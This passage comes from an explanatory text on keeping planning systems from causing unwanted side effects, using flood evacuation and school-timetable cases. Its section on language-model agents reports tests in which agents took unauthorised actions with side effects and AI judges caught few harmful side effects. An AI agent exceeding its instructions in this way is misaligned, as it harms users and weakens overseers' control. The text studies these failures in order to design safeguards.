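A designer can also require a person's approval for any plan that exceeds a size limit L or includes an action listed as irreversible. Let S(x) be the score of plan x and A(x) its size, such as the number of people it moves. Without approval, the planner maximises S(x) only over plans that satisfy A(x) ≤ L and contain no listed action.

Symbolic planners can enforce such rules directly. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz et al. (2022) study conditions that must stay false at every step of a plan. For a flood, one such condition might be "an irreversible action has begun without approval". Their planner learns during its search which situations lead unavoidably to a forbidden one, so it can abandon those early. In a large experiment, this often worked better than discarding plans only once they reached a forbidden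 situation.

The limit on what a planner may do without approval should depend on how much harm waiting does. In the ten-zone flood with a full cost of 1.5 death-equivalents per zone, a planner that omits the cost recommends evacuating all ten zones, which is 8.0 death-equivalents worse than evacuating three. Suppose that approval takes an hour, that each waiting zone loses a tenth of the benefit of evacuation in that time, and that the reviewer always corrects the mistake. If every evacuation needs approval, delaying the first three zones leads to 1.75 more deaths, so requiring approval is worthwhile only if the chance that the planner has made this mistake is above 22%. If the planner may evacuate two zones without approval, only the third has to wait. The delay then leads to 0.25 more deaths, and requiring approval for the rest is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 3%.

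The limit has to apply to the total since the emergency began. Otherwise a planner that may empty two zones an hour without approval could empty all ten in five hours. The designer also needs to decide what the planner does if nobody answers a request for approval, since floods cut telephone lines. The sensible default may be to go ahead with evacuating the zone nearest the river, but probably to wait before slaughtering a herd.

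A limit on actions doesn't protect against doing too little. Letting a town flood is as irreversible as slaughtering a herd, but it would never trigger a rule about irreversible actions. The designer can add a second rule that alerts a person whenever the plan leaves a zone with, say, more than one expected death.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Emergency services may soon use language-model agents that can send messages, change schedules and run commands. Recent tests suggest that such agents often exceed their instructions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. It counted *collateral damage*, meaning any unauthorised action with side effects, such as changing the wrong record or contacting someone the user had not intended to contact.

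| Runs | Share with collateral damage |
|---|---|
| All 2,211 runs | 15.2% |
| Runs with ambiguous instructions | 38.8% |
| Runs with other kinds of trap | 8.4% |
| Runs that achieved the user's goal, including unauthorised changes | 12.8% |

Every task contained a trap, so agents would probably cause less damage in ordinary office work. But in about one in eight successful runs, the agent also did something unauthorised, so a high completion rate is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Damage was about twice as common when the task involved several tools or records that depended on each other, and a disaster response usually involves both.

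Agents also do not become much more careful when a mistake could do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of coding agents on 69 families of server-maintenance tasks drawn from real incidents. It varied how clearly the instructions stated the aim, how clearly they identified the target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, while signs that damage could spread widely had only a weak effect. Designers therefore should not rely on agents to ask for approval when the stakes are high.

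Choosing an agent by its performance on clear instructions can also mislead. In *AM-Bench*, an agent that did better on the 48 fully specified tasks did not always do better when information was missing or ambiguous. The same change to the software that connects a language model to its tools helped some models and hurt others.

Using a second AI system to approve actions may not solve the problem. *AgentHorizon* (2026) asked AI judges to identify the mistakes in records of agents using computers. GPT-5.5, the best judge at spotting side effects, correctly labelled 24.1% of 232 harmful side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly labelled 12.1% of the side effects, and two of the ten judges labelled none. A judge's report is therefore a poor guide to which side effects occurred. The figures do not measure how often a judge would have approved a harmful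 action, because a judge may have noticed that something was wrong but called it another kind of mistake.

We can learn little about such agents from the experiments on the older methods. Turner and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues used grid games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulated robot, and Klassen and colleagues used symbolic planning problems. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on a language model, but only on single replies to a prompt. The χ² penalty gave better and steadier results there than the usual KL penalty. For single replies, though, comparing choices is the same as comparing situations, so the test could not show whether comparing situations helps an agent that takes many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for agents that use tools.

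Applying AUP to an agent that sends emails would require estimating how each email changes what the agent could do later, which is much harder than in a grid game. A limit is easier to apply, because ordinary software can enforce it without analyzing the agent's plan. For example, the program that sends evacuation orders can block any order that would take the total above two zones until a named official signs it. The agent should have no other way to send an order and no permission to change the limit.

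## Revising the objective with the people affected

An official who refuses to sign an evacuation order may have noticed a loss that the planner's objective leaves out. Overriding the order stops one bad plan, but the planner will recommend the same thing next time. The designer can instead use the objection to work out what is wrong with the objective, correct that and run the planner again.

### From an objection to a new plan

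The designer should record who objected, which part of the plan they objected to and what they expect to lose. An objection like "My mother is on oxygen and the bus takes three hours" helps the designer revise the objective because, unlike "This plan is heartless", it identifies a harm, the people who suffer it and the action that causes it.

The right correction depends on the objection. If someone disputes a prediction, such as the length of the bus ride, the designer should check the model. If they name a missing loss, the designer should add it as a term or a constraint. Sometimes removing the harm is easier than deciding how to weight it in the objective. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) covers both learning from user feedback and changing the agent's surroundings. In its example, an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. Someone could roll up the rug first. Similarly,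 officials could put oxygen on the buses.

After each correction, the designer has to recheck the whole plan. In the invented town of 100,000 residents, the planner first sends 80,000 people away because its objective leaves out the harm of the journey. Suppose the designer then estimates that harm, based on the evidence, at 7 death-equivalents per 10,000 people.

| Round | Correction | Out of town / to refuges | Objection |
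|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 80,000 / 0 | The journey harms frail residents |
| 2 | Add the harm of the journey | 0 / 100,000 | The refuges hold only 50,000 |
| 3 | Limit the refuges to 50,000 | 50,000 / 50,000 | None |

The second plan fully resolves the first objection, but nobody could carry it out. Under the corrected objective, the third plan is worth 35 death-equivalents and the first is worth 24.

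The designer should keep old objections as test cases and rerun them after every change, because a new term can undo an earlier repair.

### When to stop asking

Asking more questions is worthwhile only while the answers could improve the plan enough to justify the delay. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), use minimax regret to decide when to stop. After each answer, the planner finds the plan with the smallest worst-case regret over all the objectives that still fit the answers. It stops asking when that regret is low enough.

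One of their methods asks about the value with the widest remaining range and cuts that range in half. It chooses questions without calculating regret, so the planner can save time by checking the stopping rule only after every few questions. However, it reduces regret more slowly than their other method, which takes the current plan into account.

In the ten-zone flood, with a cost per zone between 0.5 and 3 death-equivalents, the three-zone plan had the smallest worst regret, 0.875. Suppose the planner asks whether the cost is above 1.75, the midpoint. If it is, three zones is still the best choice, and if it isn't, four zones becomes the best choice. Either way, the worst regret falls to 0.5, a reduction of 0.375 death-equivalents.

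A low regret shows only that the remaining uncertainty about the listed costs matters little. The regret calculation leaves out any cost that nobody has mentioned, such as the effect on a hospital.

### Updating the proxy at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a fixed, incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. They also studied what happens when a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each proxy can still include only J of the L attributes that people value, but the person can choose a different set of J attributes each time or switch the planner off.

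Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the planner off immediately. It could gain a tiny amount of an attribute mentioned in its objective while destroying a huge amount of an unmentioned one, and the person would see the damage too late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* planner, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a mentioned one. They also assume that utility and resource use change smoothly with the attributes, and that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility than the last and uses at least as many resources.

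Under these assumptions, the person should put the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy, those that currently give the most utility per unit of capacity. By Theorem 3, any small efficient change that raises this proxy also raises full utility, because the planner gives up something people currently value less to gain something they value more. As the attributes in the proxy grow, their sensitivity falls, so the person has to choose again before the ranking changes.

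The guarantee holds only if the planner changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy. If the planner changes the state at a rate below ε and the updates are δ apart, the state can move at most εδ between updates, and that distance has to stay within the region where Theorem 3 applies. Emptying ten zones overnight with a review the next morning would almost certainly break this condition. A planner that only proposes plans is easier to correct, because people can review each proposal before anything happens.

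The guaranteed gains can end before the system reaches the best state. In the recommender example, the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, and the lowest attributes are the most sensitive. Suppose three attributes are at 4 and the fourth is at about 7.2, for a total of 19.2. The best possible total is 20. A proxy with room for two attributes has to leave out at least one of the three at 4. The planner might take capacity from that one instead of from the fourth, and the total would fall slightly.

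Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process does reach the best state if the planner can also hold every unmentioned attribute fixed. The person then puts the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy at each update. In the same example, three updates are enough:

| Update | Attributes afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 4, 4, 7.2 | 19.2 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 5.8, 5.8 | 19.7 |
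| 2 | 4, 5, 5, 5.8 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

However, the person choosing the proxy has to know how much every attribute matters at that moment, including the ones left out. The result therefore helps when people know what they value but cannot write it all down at once. It does not help with a cost they have not noticed, unless somebody affected by the plan points it out before the next update.

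### Objectives based on a wrong picture of the planner

People may also object because they expected the planner to behave differently. Suppose an emergency manager asks for as many residents as possible to be off the flood plain by nightfall, and imagines buses taking them to a school in the next town. The planner instead has the buses leave people at the first dry lay-by, because that allows more trips. The manager never mentioned shelter because every plan they imagined included it.

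*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) argues that people start with outcomes they want to bring about or avoid, then write an objective they believe will do that. The objective fails if their beliefs about the planner or its surroundings are wrong. In one example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe state, but the supervisor believes the reverse. Any objective that looks right to the supervisor makes the machine press the wrong switch. Asking the supervisor which state they want would help, but a restated objective would rest on the same mistake.

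Their method uses the written objective to work out which outcomes might matter. It has three main steps:

1. In a model of what the user believes, find the states that no optimal plan visits and the states that every optimal plan visits. The user may want to avoid the former and reach the latter.
2. In the planner's own model, look for a plan that avoids and reaches all of them.
3. If none exists, ask about states that cause the conflict, such as "Do I need to avoid this?", and try again.

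The procedure ends when it finds a plan, proves that no plan can meet the confirmed requirements, or has no states left to ask about. Anyone implementing it should check the constraint for states the plan must visit. As printed, it requires only that the frequency of visits be at least zero, so a plan that never visits those states satisfies it. Mechergui and Sreedharan presumably intended a small positive minimum.

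They tested the method on five kinds of grid world, with four sizes of each. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, and even the slowest group of problems took less than four minutes on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats a written objective as evidence, used no questions and broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. This is weak evidence against the original method because the simplified version skipped the original's inference step.

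An earlier method also uses a plan supplied by the user. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a robot for tea and describes a plan that involves climbing a ladder to fetch good leaves. The robot cannot climb, and using the poor leaves within reach would meet the stated goal but disappoint the user. The robot therefore simulates the user's plan in the world as the user imagines it, lists what would be true at the end, and asks the user whether particular items on the list matter. It needs 4.2 questions on average to find out that the user cares about the leaves but not the ladder.

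This method needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems, because the robot could achieve everything in the user's imagined final state. In the other 12, it asked roughly 63% as many questions as a method that asked about every item.

Both sets of tests used stored answers in place of a real user and gave the methods a correct model of the user's beliefs. A real manager may give inconsistent answers, and their beliefs about the planner may be unknown. Showing the manager where each bus would stop is a simpler way to reveal the mismatch.

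### Choosing which side effects to ask about

People affected by a plan will not answer hundreds of questions, so the planner has to choose which ones to ask. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, divides the features of the world into those the planner may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. The planner leaves the last group alone until somebody gives it permission to change them.

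The planner first rules out questions whose answers could not affect its plan. In the researchers' example, a robot has to reach a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. One box and one door are not on any route that could turn out to be best, so the robot never asks about them.

It then compares sets of at most k questions. For each set, it calculates how much worse the resulting plan could be, at most, than the plan a different set would have led to. It asks the set for which this maximum loss is smallest.

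Suppose a flood-planning system can save 10 lives without any unapproved side effects. It could save 14 by driving buses across a crop field, 18 by also taking over a school, or 16 by opening a floodgate onto farmland instead. It has time to ask about two of the three side effects.

| Questions | Worst case | Lives saved, compared with the best pair of questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and school | Only the floodgate is acceptable | 10 instead of 16 | 6 |
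| Field and floodgate | Only the field and school are acceptable | 14 instead of 18 | 4 |
| School and floodgate | Only the field and school are acceptable | 10 instead of 18 | 8 |

The planner should ask about the field and the floodgate, even though the best plan uses the field and the school. If it asks only about the best plan's side effects and the answer is no, it has no good alternative.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. The method matched an exhaustive search wherever they could compare the two, and it beat a faster method that builds up the questions greedily, especially when there were many relevant carpets and few questions. The greedy method did about as well when users were very likely to approve everything.

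*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, covers the case where no plan is safe without permission. The aim then is to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible.

The minimax-regret method can become too slow. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's tests, which treated every feature as unknown, it solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. It also treats leaving things unchanged as safe, so in a flood the designer would have to include the deaths from inaction in each plan's score, as the example above does.

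### Boston's school start times

People can reject a plan that does well on its stated goals, as happened when Boston tried to change its school timetable. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the school district held a competition in 2016 for a better way to plan bus routes and start times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won, and its routes cut the bus fleet by 7% in 2017.

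The team then turned to start times. A bus can serve several schools if they start at different times, so the cost of changing one school's start time depends on when the others start. *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) combined an estimate of bus costs with the district's other goals, mainly starting high schools later, because early starts make teenagers lose sleep, and sending young children home before late afternoon. The proposed schedule cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8:00 from about three-quarters to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from a third to 15%.

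The schedule would have changed start times at about 85% of the district's schools. When families saw it in December 2017, many protested. Some young children would have started at 7:15 and finished in the early afternoon, so parents would have had to change their working hours or pay for more childcare. The district withdrew the schedule before the end of the month. K-12 Dive reports similar opposition elsewhere, with parents worried about after-school activities, transport and meal times.

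With so many schools moving, the objective cannot have put much weight on disruption to existing routines, the switching cost described earlier. Suppose moving a school saves $50,000 a year on buses and affects 400 families. The move is worthwhile if the disruption costs each family less than $125 a year. If the disruption instead costs each family $500 once, the total is $200,000, which the savings cover in four years. Families bear the disruption at once, while the benefits arrive over many years and may go to other people.

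The protests were poor evidence of the schedule's overall value. Parents whose children would have got better start times had less reason to protest, and parents with inflexible jobs may have found it harder to attend meetings. Bertsimas later told an audience that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". But a parent who cannot collect a child at 1:30 has identified a real problem, whether or not the schedule is better overall.

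The old timetable was also unfair. Bertsimas and colleagues found that white pupils were more likely to have convenient start times, and the new timetable would have shared those times more evenly. A penalty for every change would have protected the families that the old timetable favoured. A designer can avoid this by counting disruption as a temporary harm and measuring separately who ends up with the good and bad times. The designer should also survey a random sample of families, including those who would gain, instead of relying on whoever complains.

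### San Francisco's revised timetable

In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin describe a different approach they took in San Francisco. They argue that earlier attempts to optimise school timetables failed because of policy problems, even when the algorithms were good. Officials need time to learn what they want, and they cannot do that if they have to wait for researchers to produce another schedule after each request.

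The researchers therefore built a fast algorithm that let officials explore many schedules. When officials or residents raised a concern, the district could look for a schedule that addressed it and see how much the change would add to transport costs. Officials did not have to state all their priorities correctly at the start.

In August 2021 the district changed the schedule at all 133 of its schools. Delarue and colleagues put the transport savings at more than $5 million a year. They also surveyed about 27,000 parents and staff in 2022 and interpret the results as evidence that the approach worked.

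San Francisco changed as many schools as it could, so the contrast with Boston does not show that people accept only small changes. It also does not prove that consultation made the difference, because the new timetable arrived as pupils were returning from pandemic closures, when many routines had already broken down, and a California law was about to require later start times for high schools. A survey of people living with the new schedule cannot show what they would have thought of one designed without these revisions. The stronger lesson is that a planner that can quickly produce a revised schedule lets people see what their request would make worse before they commit to it.

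### Asking a model questions in plain language

Officials usually need an expert to test a change to a planning model. *OptiChat* uses language models to let them test changes themselves, once an expert has written the planning model in code. Users can ask why no plan satisfies the constraints, how sensitive the result is, or why the planner did not choose some alternative. They can also look up a number or test a change such as a larger workforce.

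To answer a "why not" question, OptiChat adds a constraint that forces the alternative and solves the problem again.

If the solver found the best plan, no alternative can score higher on the planner's own objective, so a lower score for the alternative does not prove that the recommendation is right. The gap between the two scores is useful because it is the break-even value for any extra harm that the recommended plan causes and the objective omits.

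The developers tested OptiChat on 172 questions about 24 planning models. The table gives results for two of the language models they tried.

| Type of question | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Why no plan is possible | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Look up data | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Sensitivity | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| What if | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Why not | 62.2% | 78.4% |

OptiChat's results are weakest for "why not" questions, which are the most useful to someone who objects to a plan. For most other questions, it calls functions that experts wrote in advance, but for "why not" it must write new code for each alternative. Of all o3's mistakes, 65% were errors of logic, such as a constraint that did not match the question. Code with such an error can run normally and return a plausible number. Newer language models may make fewer of these errors, but an official should still ask to see the plan behind the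 answer and check that it contains the requested change.

Experts with at least a year's experience of optimisation wrote the test questions, so the results measure how often OptiChat answers well-formed questions correctly, but not whether residents could use it to find a missing cost.

### When there is no time to consult

Much of the work of revising an emergency planning system's objective can happen before an emergency. In an exercise, residents, hospital staff and bus crews can look at several plans and object to them. The designer can then revise the objective and record which side effects people accept, which they forbid and which they disagree about. This leaves fewer questions to put to people during a flood. The record should have an expiry date, because a school that was empty last summer may now house patients.

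While officials wait for a reply during the emergency, they can carry out the part of the plan that no answer would change. Both answers to the earlier question about the midpoint lead to emptying at least three zones, so only the fourth has to wait. If an hour's delay again loses a tenth of the benefit, the loss in the fourth zone is at most 0.125 of a life, and asking the question still reduces the worst regret from 0.875 to 0.625.

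The question should go to someone who can answer it immediately. A hospital's duty manager can say whether patients can travel, but arranging a public meeting takes more than an hour. For questions about what people would accept, districts can choose a small panel of residents in advance and call them when needed. If nobody answers, leaving every unapproved feature unchanged may be reasonable for a crop field but not for a locked gate on the only road out.

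Some people will object only after officials have acted. The designer should keep the forecast, the objective and the rejected alternatives, so that when people report what they lost, the designer can rerun the planner for the same night with those losses included. The review should cover residents who stayed, residents who left and the towns that took them in. It should also use the forecast officials had at the time, because in hindsight almost any precaution taken where the ground stayed dry would look like a mistake.
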